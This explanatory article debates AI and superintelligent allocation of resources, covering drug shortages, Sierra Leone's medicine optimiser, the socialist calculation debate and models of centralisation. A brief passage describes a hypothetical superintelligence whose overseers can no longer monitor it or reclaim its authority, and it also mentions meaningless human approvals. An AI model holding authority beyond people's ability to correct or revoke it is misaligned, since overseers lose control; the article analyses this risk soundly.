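# Superintelligent AI in supply chains and government: the case for and against automated allocation of resources

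## What handing allocation to AI would mean

Allocation means deciding who gets scarce goods, services, money or capacity, and when. Markets do much of this through prices, firms through contracts and delivery schedules, and governments through budgets, eligibility rules and waiting lists. Computers have long helped with the calculations, but economists, officials and AI researchers now disagree about whether AI should make the decisions. They also disagree about whether the answer changes if the AI is a superintelligence, meaning it outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and administration.

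### Who decides in a medicine shortage

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene damaged a North Carolina factory owned by the medical supplier Baxter. The plant supplied about 60% of the intravenous (IV) fluids in the United States, according to the hospital study *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage*. Baxter put all of its fluids "on allocation", meaning that each customer could buy only a set share of its normal order. For the fluids in highest demand, the trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that customers who bought directly from Baxter got 40% and distributors got 10%, until the company raised both to 60% on 9 October. Baxter also raised the share of IV solutions and nutrition products to 100% for designated children's hospitals because their patients are especially vulnerable, according to the American Hospital Association bulletin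 *Baxter to Increase Allocations for IV Solution Supplies to Hospitals Effective Today* (2024).

In most markets a shortage raises the price, which draws in new supply. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *Drug Shortages* (2025) that prescription drugs do not work this way, generics least of all. Low profits give manufacturers little reason to enter the market or keep spare capacity, so firms ration by contract and past purchases. The drug wholesaler Cencora tells customers in *Your patients are our priority* that it or the manufacturer sets their purchase limits from historical usage, and that it reviews those limits daily.

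Officials have a limited, rule-bound role in managing medicine shortages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can speed up its reviews, extend expiry dates and allow imports. In 2024 it allowed imports of IV fluids. It can encourage a manufacturer to produce more, but it cannot buy the drugs itself. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Medicine supply management* describes a further tool available to officials in England, the "serious shortage protocol", which sets out when pharmacies may dispense an alternative medicine or a different quantity.

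Hospitals made the last allocation choices. For *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage*, Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues (2026) surveyed members of a national task force on critical care. Eleven of the 17 who answered said their hospitals had limited which patients could receive fluids, and five said theirs had cancelled elective surgery. The task force has about 200 members, so the survey is more useful for describing how hospitals chose than for estimating how common each measure was. Baxter restored the plant's production in under five months, according to its own *Hurricane Helene Summary*, and later lifted nearly all of its limits.

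Sierra Leone leaves much more of the choice to software. Its National Medical Supplies Agency distributes free medicines for pregnant women and young children once a quarter. Until 2023 it worked mainly from a spreadsheet, which district pharmacists often corrected by hand, and about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled. Some clinics ran out while others held more than they could use. Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, describe the system that took over, which works in two steps. A statistical model first forecasts demand for each product at each clinic. At the first deployment there were at most 37 monthly records for any such pair, many of them unreliable, so the model pools data across clinics and leans on population estimates where records are poor. An optimiser then divides the national stock. In simplified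 form, for each product it solves:

minimise the average of Σₙ max(dₙ − aₙ, 0), subject to Σₙ aₙ ≤ S

Here aₙ is the quantity that clinic n receives, dₙ is the quantity its patients turn out to need, and S is the stock in the central warehouses. The term max(dₙ − aₙ, 0) is the clinic's shortfall, which is zero if it has enough. Since nobody knows dₙ in advance, the program takes many possible values from the forecast and minimises the average shortfall over them. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even at national scale.

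The government tried the system in five of its 16 districts, chosen at random. The researchers estimate that patients there consumed 19% more of the allocated products than they would have otherwise, and other methods gave estimates from 15% to 27%. The trial covered few districts, and the team that built the tool also evaluated it. Consumption is also an indirect measure of what the optimiser is designed to improve, because clinics do not record the patients they turn away. Still, the result holds across quite different comparisons, including one with products that the agency still allocated in the old way. The government has since extended the tool to all its public clinics, for $30 a month in server fees.

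### Planners, agents and infrastructure

The Sierra Leone agency is a small-scale planner, a single decision-maker, human or machine, that sets allocations for many producers and users at once. Its software minimises a formula called an objective function, which defines what counts as better or worse.

The software is not an AI agent, though. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and takes actions along the way, such as placing orders or deciding applications. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, points out that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, although the word "agent" can suggest complete independence.

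The US government now uses "superintelligence" differently from AI developers. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and defines it to cover the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A government chatbot qualifies under that definition. Developers typically mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The dispute over allocation is about superintelligence in the developers' sense. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher standard, requiring a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem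 with the technology of 2010.

An allocation system becomes an infrastructure layer when other institutions depend on it for routine decisions and cannot easily replace it. The World Economic Forum's *Intelligent Infrastructure* (2026) describes AI in power grids, ports and cities as a "governing orchestration layer" that coordinates the whole system, but that phrase doesn't cover whether others could manage without it. The Baxter plant is a fair physical comparison for this dependence. About half the hospitals in the survey had backup suppliers, and none of those hospitals obtained enough fluid to end its shortage. Sierra Leone's tool serves the whole public system, but staff could presumably go back to the spreadsheet it replaced. That would be harder after ten years without anyone allocating medicines by hand.

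### Three places where AI might allocate

Logistics is the movement of goods within and between firms. It involves deciding how much stock to hold, what to order, and which customer to supply first. A firm that automates these decisions usually knows what it wants from them and bears much of the loss from mistakes. Its customers can switch to another supplier if there is one.

Allocation across an economy is a much larger task, because the planner must also decide what to produce and with which inputs. The Sierra Leone tool takes the stock of medicines as given, since donors provide most of it, and does not calculate whether the same money would have done more good if spent on nurses' pay or road repairs. A planner for a whole economy would have to make that kind of comparison continually for every product.

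Public administration covers decisions that officials make under law, such as granting a permit or a benefit. People may have a right to what they ask for, and to know why if they are refused. Speed and cost matter too, but a fast system is still a failure if it refuses people unlawfully.

One system can belong to two of these domains. The medicines tool, for example, both runs a supply chain and delivers a public entitlement. But evidence from one domain does not automatically apply to another. Good results in a warehouse are weak evidence that a planner could set the output of steel, or that an applicant got a fair hearing.

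### How much authority the system has

Delegation means giving a system authority to decide, and it comes in degrees. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled work under the sea. A recent scale, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), grades agents by what is left for the user to do, from operating the agent to merely observing it. For allocation, four degrees are enough:

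- The system advises. The FDA has been developing analytic tools that may help its staff predict disruptions in drug supply. Staff read the output and decide what to do.
- The system acts subject to approval. In Sierra Leone the software produces a complete allocation, which national and district planners review and can override before the medicines move.
- The system acts alone and people review its decisions later. The World Economic Forum's examples include infrastructure that reroutes traffic or rebalances electricity loads in real time. Nobody can approve each adjustment at that speed, so any check on individual decisions has to come afterwards.
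- The system acts alone and people have no practical way to reverse the arrangement. The example here is hypothetical. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a superintelligence with binding authority over a limited field of policy, whose human overseers may no longer understand it well enough to monitor it or take the authority back.

The last degree concerns the whole arrangement. Individual decisions are often irreversible at every degree. Once a patient has received a bag of saline, for example, no other patient can have it.

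A system's formal degree of autonomy can also differ from its real one. Sierra Leone's planners make the final decisions, yet the overlap between what the software proposed and what they sent out ranged from 0.89 to 1, where 1 means no change. Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that planners accepted the tool, but the overlap alone is equally consistent with some of them having stopped checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems for any agent that works by asking permission.

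### Present systems and superintelligence

In late 2026, no AI system allocates resources for a whole economy, but AI agents complete long software tasks, and some governments are deploying them in their own offices. Genewein and colleagues' report gives the example of a 500,000-line program converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The United Arab Emirates aims to use agents in half of its government sectors and services within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. More than half of US federal agencies are planning pilots, but fewer than a third have a framework for overseeing them, the business news site PYMNTS reported.

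Nobody has tested a superintelligence in any of these roles, so the evidence comes from much weaker systems and applies only in part. Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligence may be very different from what we would expect by extrapolating from today's AI. This weakens the evidence on both sides. An agent may order too much stock because it has lost track of a delivery, but a superintelligence might not make that mistake. Similarly, a tool's success in dividing 36 medical products is poor evidence that AI could allocate everything well.

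Greater ability may well remove errors of reasoning, but it will not remove every limit. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Some of the information a planner needs may never reach it as data. In Sierra Leone, the records have the most gaps in the poorer regions, where clinics are short of staff. The software fills some of these gaps with census and satellite data, and a more capable system could probably fill more, though how many more is disputed.

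Hospitals' interests conflict in a shortage, however well the planner reasons. When there is only enough fluid for 60% of orders, sending more to one hospital leaves less for the others. The common rule of rationing by past orders also favors some hospitals over others. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026), a trade magazine, describes how smaller hospitals, with fewer suppliers and less bargaining power, feel a shortage first under such methods.

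The choice of objective function raises the same difficulty. Chung and colleagues could have set their optimiser to minimise the number of clinics that run out, but they point out that it might then have sent nothing to a few of the busiest clinics to keep all the others well stocked. They chose instead to minimise the units of medicine that clinics needed but did not receive. That looks like the better choice, but they would still have had to make it even with a more accurate forecast.

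Whether AI should have authority over allocation is also a separate question from how well it would allocate. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. Legislatures do hand decisions to experts, such as central banks, but according to Rost this works because the legislature can watch how the experts perform and take the power back. A superintelligence might make better decisions than a central bank and still fail that condition. A finding that AI allocates well would therefore support using it, but would not settle who may give it binding power or on what terms.

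### The positions and the disputed questions

There are four main positions in the debate. Some people hold that sufficiently capable AI would make central planning work where human planners failed. Defenders of markets reply that AI cannot replace prices and local judgment. They argue that a planner without markets cannot compare the costs of alternative uses (the calculation problem), and that the relevant facts are spread among millions of people (the knowledge problem). A more practical group wants to use AI in government offices because they expect it to make service faster and more consistent. Others argue that control over allocation must stay divided, however well any single system performs.

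Supporters and critics disagree on five questions. Evidence already exists on two: how reliably AI agents run supply chains, and what happened when governments automated decisions about individuals. The third, whether a planner can do without market prices, is mainly a question for economic theory, though it also depends on what computers can solve. The last two are who chooses the goal and whether people can hold a more capable system to account. Both would need answers even if the system never made a mistake.

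## The case for a central AI planner

The idea of replacing markets with calculation is older than the electronic computer. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not work. If the state owns every factory and machine, he reasoned, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner who wants to build a railway then cannot tell which way of building it costs least. This is now known as the calculation problem. Supporters of planning have been answering Mises ever since, and their answers have relied increasingly on computing power.

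### Lange's planning board

Economists already knew that an efficient socialist economy and a perfectly competitive market would have to satisfy the same equations. Critics such as Friedrich Hayek replied that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to find the answer without solving them. He began by separating two meanings of "price": the rate at which people exchange goods in a market, and, more generally, the terms on which alternatives are available. A planner needs only the second. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, describe how his system would run:

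1. A planning board announces an "accounting price" for every means of production, such as steel or machine tools.
2. Managers of state enterprises take these prices as fixed. They choose the cheapest combination of inputs and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
3. Households decide what to buy and where to work, given the prices and wages they face.
4. The board raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and repeats the process until supply meets demand everywhere.

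The board only has to notice shortages and surpluses. It does not need to know how a steelworks operates, so the scheme is much less demanding than a plan that fixes every factory's output from the centre.

Lange and his allies also thought planners could improve on the market. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) summarises their argument that socialists could work out what a market economy would do without having to accept the result as best for society. For example, Lange wanted planners to decide how income was distributed and to count costs such as pollution that private firms ignore.

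But Cottrell and Cockshott, who support planning themselves, point out a gap in the scheme. While prices are still settling, enterprises will request more of some inputs than exist. In a market, scarce steel goes to whoever pays most, but Lange's board has no such rule, so one shortage could halt a whole chain of factories before the price had risen enough to end the shortage. Lange also simply assumed that prices would eventually settle.

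By 1967 Lange thought computers had made trial and error in setting prices unnecessary. In his essay *The Computer and the Market*, he wrote that he would now put the equations on a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". A computer can try thousands of wrong prices without anyone losing income, whereas real price swings hurt people and may never settle down. He conceded that some economic problems would be too large or too costly for any computer. Socialist countries already sold consumer goods through markets, and he expected sales there to confirm or correct the computed forecasts.

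Lange's boldest claim in that essay is that a planner can guide long-term investment in a way markets never could. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions. He noted, for example, that nobody wanted a television set until there was a television industry. A planner can instead choose an objective, such as the largest rise in national income over a given period, and compute the prices that would apply as the plan unfolds.

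### Shadow prices in a small depot

The computed prices Lange had in mind come from linear programming, the method behind Sierra Leone's medicine allocations. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed an early form of it in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide work among its machines. He later shared a Nobel prize in economics for his work on the best use of scarce resources.

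Suppose a depot sends out loads of medicine and food, and is short of both trucks and cold storage:

| | Truck-hours | Cold-storage places | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One medicine load | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| One food load | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Available each day | 24 | 6 | |

If m is the number of medicine loads and f the number of food loads, the planner's problem is:

maximise 5m + 4f, subject to 6m + 4f ≤ 24 and m + 2f ≤ 6

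Sending only medicine uses up the trucks after four loads, which are worth 20, and leaves two cold places empty. Sending only food fills the cold store after three loads, worth 12, while half the truck-hours go unused. The best plan uses everything: 3 medicine loads and 1.5 food loads, worth 21. (The half load is no problem if the depot sends three food loads every two days.)

The same calculation gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the best achievable result would improve with one more unit. With a 25th truck-hour the depot could reach 21.75, so a truck-hour has a shadow price of 0.75. A seventh cold place would bring the total to 21.5, so a place has a shadow price of 0.5. These figures hold only within limits. Beyond 36 truck-hours, for instance, the cold store would be the only bottleneck and more truck-hours would add nothing.

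Within those limits, the depot can use shadow prices much as a firm uses market prices. A medicine load uses resources worth 6 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 = 5, exactly its value, and a food load uses resources worth 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. If a hospital asks for blood, and each load is worth 3 and needs 3 truck-hours and 1 cold place, the resources come to 2.75. The manager can see that the blood is worth sending without recalculating the whole plan. The planner can also use these prices to judge whether to hire another truck or build more cold storage. Mises thought nobody could make such comparisons without a market.

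Lange's board could find the same numbers by trial and error. If it charged 0.5 for a truck-hour and 0.5 for a cold place, both kinds of load would look profitable and managers would ask for too many trucks. If it charged 1 for a truck-hour, neither kind would be profitable and the trucks would stand idle. At 0.75, both would break even. But managers would then have no reason to prefer three medicine loads to two, so in a case like this the board would have to tell them the quantities as well.

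A planner can therefore compute price-like numbers without a market, provided its data are right. Suppose a flooded road means that a medicine load actually takes 8 truck-hours, and only the drivers know. The planner's schedule would need 30 truck-hours, but the depot has 24. The best plan is now 2 loads of each kind, worth 18, with shadow prices of 0.5 for a truck-hour and 1 for a cold place. The planner still ranks an extra truck-hour above an extra cold place, although the truck-hour is worth only half as much. The planner also cannot check the values of 5 and 4, because somebody chose them.

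US electricity grid operators already work in ways that closely resemble Lange's scheme, according to Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post hostile to central planning. They collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it, by location and sometimes for periods as short as five minutes, and an optimisation program then decides which plants will run. This is good evidence that a central program can coordinate many producers quickly, but weaker evidence for planning without markets, because the program relies on offers and bids from firms with their own money at stake.

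### A plan for ten million products

A depot with two products is a long way from an economy. By one estimate that Cottrell and Cockshott cite, the Soviet economy had about 10 million distinct products. They nevertheless argued in 1993 that a computer could plan an economy of that size in full detail. Their method starts from physical quantities, meaning how much of each input goes into each product, and uses hours of labour as the common unit of cost:

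vᵢ = lᵢ + aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the total labour needed for one unit of product i, lᵢ is the labour that its makers put in directly, and aᵢⱼ is the amount of product j that they use up. A tractor's total includes the work of the people who made its steel and of those who mined the ore. More importantly for a plan, the planner can start with a list of the final goods it wants and use the same data to work out how much of everything the economy must produce to make them, including the steel that goes into steelmaking machinery.

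Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long a supercomputer of the mid-1980s would take to solve 10 million such equations:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Solve the equations exactly | about 1.5 million years |
| Approximate the answer in 20 rounds | about 3 years |
| Approximate it, skipping inputs that a product does not use | about 17 minutes |

The approximation can start with each product's direct labour, then add the labour used to make its inputs, then the labour used to make those inputs' own inputs, and so on until the additions are too small to matter. The computer avoids the most work by ignoring the zeros in the full table. If a typical product directly uses about 100 of the 10 million possible inputs, nearly all the numbers in the table are zero.

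Boboc, in *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning*, cites Lucas Engelhardt's calculation that the world's leading supercomputers would need around 10.5 quintillion years to allocate 80,000 goods among six billion people. Engelhardt's planner decides how much of every good each person receives, which gives 480 trillion equations, whereas Cottrell and Cockshott's planner decides what to produce and lets people choose what to consume. The size of Engelhardt's figure also suggests that he used the exact method, in which the work grows with the cube of the number of equations. Computing time therefore seems a weak objection to planning production, at least if simple proportional equations describe production well enough.

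Labour hours are a more doubtful part of the proposal. Mises had objected that they leave out the cost of natural resources and treat all labour as alike. Total labour hours would work as shadow prices if labour were the only scarce resource, but the depot is short of trucks and cold storage, and counting drivers' hours wouldn't show that. A planner could keep Cottrell and Cockshott's physical data and fast methods but replace labour hours with shadow prices for each scarce resource, though that makes the calculation harder.

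Cottrell and Cockshott also proposed ways to keep the plan up to date. Each enterprise would record its production methods in a spreadsheet on a cheap personal computer, and a national network would send the figures to the planners. An "innovation budget" would set aside part of society's labour for experiments with new products and processes. At least two separate agencies would fund these experiments, so that a good idea had more than one chance. Planners would add whatever succeeded to the regular plan. Cottrell and Cockshott accepted that planning would be "in trouble" if the calculations could not keep pace with changes in technology and demand.

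Mises had argued that no human mind could compare all the possible uses of resources without a common unit such as money. In 1993, Cottrell and Cockshott replied that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, might be able to. A butterfly, for example, does no arithmetic when it balances the energy each wing movement uses against the nectar it may lead to. But they only suggested this, and the one specific proposal they mention, from earlier work by Cockshott, still relied on arithmetic.

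No country has tried planning at this level of detail. The first Soviet model of this type, in 1960, distinguished only 157 products. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), by the Dutch pension investor APG, describes how Chile set out in the early 1970s to manage its economy from a computerised control room in Santiago, until a military coup ended the project. Supporters can fairly say that past failures happened before computers were good enough, but they have no successful example to cite.

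### What AI is supposed to add

The planner did not know that the road to the depot had flooded, and a faster computer would not have helped. The newer argument for central planning is that AI can supply the missing information as well as do the calculation.

In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted by Robson and Tosi in *AI and Political Economy*, asked what would follow if planners' computing power improved tremendously: "Would Hayek then be happy with central planning?" In a Project Syndicate column that June, he described the hope behind "AI socialism", which is that AI can absorb and interpret so much data that it might let a planner find better allocations than markets do. He does not share this hope. He calls it an interesting thought experiment but only a superficial answer to Hayek, and he would worry about concentrated power even if the AI could do everything the market does.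 The legal scholar Feng Xiang, whom Robson and Tosi also quote, is more confident. He claims that AI presents "for the first time, a real alternative to the market signals", because it can manage complex systems by processing vast amounts of information through constant feedback.

Martin Sandbu brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2026 column in the *Financial Times*. In APG's summary, he suggests that AI may undermine the strongest argument against central planning, which is that no planner could ever gather enough information. In a stronger passage quoted by Streetwise Professor, Sandbu writes that AI offers the promise of "transcending price information altogether", because it could predict who wants, needs or can produce what, and at what cost, better than prices do. Streetwise Professor also reports that he points to the algorithms that already predict what people will buy.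 Both APG and Streetwise Professor reject his conclusion. One of Streetwise Professor's objections, specific to this proposal, is that the AI would learn from market transactions, which would stop once it took over allocation.

Kommersant's *Коммунизм на открытом коде*, a Russian report on an article in *The Economist*, describes a similar idea under discussion in China: a planned economy managed by AI instead of officials. The AI would track purchases and inventories in real time and decide how much of each product to make. Supporters expect this to prevent both shortages and overproduction.

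Applied to the depot example, Sandbu's proposal means that AI could estimate the numbers in the table, including the values of 5 and 4, from what people do. This goes well beyond Lange, whose board waited for shortages to appear. The proposal is plausible for things that generate data, such as a truck's journey times or a family's weekly shopping, but less so for a product that nobody has yet made.

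### Headquarters and local managers

The most careful argument that AI favours central control is narrower. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, consider AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can, and ask who should own and control productive assets once it exists. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. It has three stages:

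1. The parties agree who will own the assets, such as the cafés and their ovens. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one.
2. Each party makes investments that no contract can fully specify. A manager might spend months learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. They produce and divide the proceeds.

Ownership matters because it affects how the parties divide the proceeds, and therefore how much each is willing to invest. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party's share is the amount it adds when the three parties join the business one at a time, averaged over all the possible orders. The two managers cannot do business with each other until headquarters has joined.

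Two numbers then decide which form of ownership does better:

- **The coordination multiplier, λ**, is 1 or more. It measures how much more a manager's extra investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it works with one alone. If λ is 1.5, coordination makes the investment 50% more productive.
- **The local autonomy parameter, α**, lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of that yield that a manager who owned her café could still obtain without headquarters.

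The main result takes only a few steps. Let v be what a little extra investment yields when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café. In a third of the possible orders she joins last, and then ownership makes no difference. In a sixth she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. Her investment then adds λv if headquarters owns both cafés, but only v if she owns hers. In the remaining half she joins before headquarters. If she owns her café she can produce αv alone, and if she does not she can produce nothing. Leaving out the part that never changes, her incentive to invest is:

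- λv/6 under central ownership
- v/6 + αv/2 under local ownership

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the assets, so when this condition holds, everyone invests more and the business earns more. If managers could achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough. At α = 0.2, λ must exceed 1.6, and at α = 1, it must exceed 4. Central ownership can still do better below the threshold, for example if headquarters' own investment matters a great deal.

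This version leaves out the obstacle Hayek thought decisive, that the manager knows things headquarters does not. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add it by treating her knowledge as an asset that only she can own and without which her café is worthless. When headquarters works with only one manager, the other café is useless to them both because its own manager's knowledge is missing, so they gain nothing from coordination. Central ownership then no longer strengthens headquarters' incentives, but it still takes away the manager's fallback. Local ownership is therefore always better once the model includes the manager's knowledge.

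AI changes the result by making local knowledge transferable. It can turn paper archives into searchable data and find patterns that no person would notice. It can also learn from recordings of skilled people at work, capturing some of their tacit knowledge, the know-how they use but cannot fully put into words or data. Once the manager's knowledge can move to headquarters along with the café, the first condition applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that knowledge can also move the other way. Managers may be able to run things on their own if AI gives them what only headquarters used to know, although strong gains from coordination would still favour the centre.

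The second way AI favours the centre is by raising the amount of information that one decision-maker can handle. For this the model has N managers, and headquarters can attend to at most K of their assets in each round of decisions. If the managers are all alike, central ownership does better when:

**λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))**

With two managers and K = 2, this is the earlier condition again. For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, the threshold falls steeply as headquarters' capacity rises:

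| Cafés headquarters can handle (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 12.0 |
| 25 | about 4.8 |
| 50 | about 2.4 |
| 100 | about 1.2 |

A headquarters that can follow only ten cafés would need coordination to make investment twelve times as productive, which is hard to imagine. One that can follow all 100 would need a gain of about 20%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is raising K, the number of sites a headquarters can follow, because models can now take in much longer documents, look up facts in large databases and respond faster.

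Part of that steep fall comes from the severe assumption that a café headquarters owns but cannot attend to adds nothing to what headquarters and the café's manager could produce together. In practice the manager would probably carry on somehow. If such a café added the ordinary, uncoordinated amount v, the threshold would be about 3.0 for K = 10 and would remain about 1.2 for K = 100. Greater capacity would still favour the centre, but a headquarters with limited capacity would look much less hopeless.

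The model also makes the simplifying assumption that coordination multiplies the yield by the same λ whether headquarters links two cafés or 90. The thresholds specify how large the gains from coordination would have to be, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real industry, so they do not show how large the gains are. They do cite the growth of retail chains as early evidence of centralisation.

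The model also concerns ownership and incentives within a business, not a national plan. It does not cover how much bread a country should bake, or whether the flour would do more good elsewhere. A chain that easily met the condition could still buy its flour and rent its shops at market prices. The model's direct predictions are larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Anyone who extends it to a single planner for the whole economy also has to show that the planner could do without the prices those firms use, which the model does not address.

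### Why AI might leave decisions dispersed

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons of their own why decisions might stay with local people or machines. The first is that AI learns common patterns well but may fail in situations that are rare in its data. An experienced radiologist, for example, may recognise an unusual disease that a model misses. Some people's tastes are also too unusual to predict. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these human advantages to shrink as AI gathers more data and learns from fewer examples.

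Communication delay would remain even if machines made every decision. A signal cannot travel faster than light, and links sometimes fail. Trading firms place their computers next to the exchange because milliseconds matter, and a Mars rover has to operate without waiting for instructions because a message from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Delay matters little for most allocation. A central system can easily decide tomorrow's deliveries of saline, but it may be too slow to balance a power grid after a sudden fault.

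Contracts among machines would also be incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. AI systems that react to one another create new possibilities faster than anyone could write rules for them. An AI running a port may therefore need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens, as a human manager does. However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which a single AI agent often matched or outperformed a group of cooperating agents. If that holds for larger tasks, one central system may have an advantage over many local ones.

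Law can keep decisions dispersed even where centralisation would be more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, and privacy rules can stop a company or a government from combining everyone's data. Rules in health care, transport and criminal justice may require that a person be able to review, correct or stop an automated decision. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence, however good an automated alternative is.

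Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these exceptions will probably cover a shrinking share of the economy. They expect much more centralisation overall, but not soon or at a steady pace. They write that local decision-makers may do better in periods of upheaval or rapid innovation because they can react at once to what they see.

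## The case for prices and dispersed decisions

Unlike the café chain in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a planner for a whole economy would have no outside prices to consult. Defenders of markets, many of them from the Austrian school of economics of Mises and Hayek, give four reasons why that matters, which concern the cost of capital goods, facts scattered among many people, products that nobody has tried yet, and people's incentives to misreport. Progress in AI affects each differently. A useful test is to imagine a planner that can solve any set of equations instantly but has no more data than a real one would.

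### Costs without owners

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) supposed that planners already know which consumer goods they want, and he did not assume that they would be stupid or corrupt. He even allowed consumers to trade their rations. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, the planners could learn from that rate. But no such rate could form between a crane and a tonne of steel, because nobody would trade them.

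Mises wrote that planners can easily choose between 1,000 hectolitres of wine and 500 of oil, because they need only know which they prefer. It is harder to find the most economical way to make the wine. A lone farmer can compare extra pasture with extra hunting, since each takes only a few steps. A country choosing between hydroelectric power and a bigger coal mine has to compare long chains of labour, iron and machinery, and Mises saw no way to add these up without money prices.

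In a market, a builder who pays 100 for a crane has to outbid everyone else who could use it, so the price roughly measures the opportunity cost, which is what others give up by leaving the crane with him. If he can't make a profit at that price, somebody else probably has a better use for it.

Mises considered a compromise in which state enterprises sell to one another. He argued that when the coal enterprise supplies the iron enterprise, a real price forms only if each owns its mines or furnaces, and the system is then no longer socialist. His one exception was an economy in which nothing ever changed, where planners could in theory keep the arrangements left by the last market.

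Unlimited computing removes much of this argument. Mises noticed that planners could value a machine by working out which needs would go unmet without it, which is close to a shadow price. The depot's shadow prices for truck-hours and cold-storage places are in the same units, although Mises thought planners could not express such values in a common unit.

Today's Austrian economists put the objection differently. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* that the hard part is finding the few economically worthwhile production plans among the many that are technically possible. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) reply in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that optimisation finds them, because a planner can enter many ways of making each product and the best plan will use only those worth their cost.

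That answer holds if the list of methods and the objective are right. But the market price of a crane also reflects what rival owners expect cranes to earn over the next ten years, and an owner who guesses badly loses money. A shadow price reflects only the planner's forecast. Mises's argument therefore survives as a point about judging the future and losing money on bad judgments, and faster arithmetic doesn't improve those judgments or make the planner bear the losses.

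Market prices leave things out too. Mises conceded that someone planning a waterworks cannot include the beauty of a threatened waterfall in the accounts, except for what tourists pay to see it. People can weigh beauty and health directly, as he thought, but a factory owner whose smoke harms people downwind has no financial reason to do so. Prices also reflect a need only if someone will pay to meet it. The women and children who receive free medicines in Sierra Leone might be able to pay very little for them.

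Smoke and unmet need are good reasons to correct markets but weaker reasons to abolish them. A planner can include both in its objective function, but a government can also tax the smoke, give poor people money or medicine, and leave most other prices alone.

### Facts that never reach the centre

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) conceded more to the planners than Mises did. He granted that a single mind with all the relevant data would face a problem of pure logic, though it would still need price-like numbers to solve it. He objected that nobody ever has all the data, because the data exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people.

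Hayek mainly meant knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge. One person knows of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays, and a shipper makes a living by filling vessels that would otherwise sail half empty. Such facts change daily, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because of change. For example, when one supplier fails to deliver, another has to step in at once.

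Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises. Users cut back and switch to substitutes, and the users of those substitutes adjust in turn. Few of them know which event caused the change, and they don't need to, because the price is all they need to decide how much to use.

AI has weakened Hayek's argument because it can gather facts as well as process them. Hayek believed that statistics could not capture knowledge of time and place, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. But a modern database can keep a separate record of every pallet's position and temperature. The depot's planner could not learn about the flooded road from computing power alone, but a language model can read the drivers' messages about it.

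Tacit knowledge is harder to collect. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, gave driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace. The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, acknowledges in *AI won’t fix central planning* that self-driving cars now exist, but it offers a harder case. A bank manager meets a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong but can't list the cues. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but someone would first have to choose what to record, and that choice depends on her kind of judgment.

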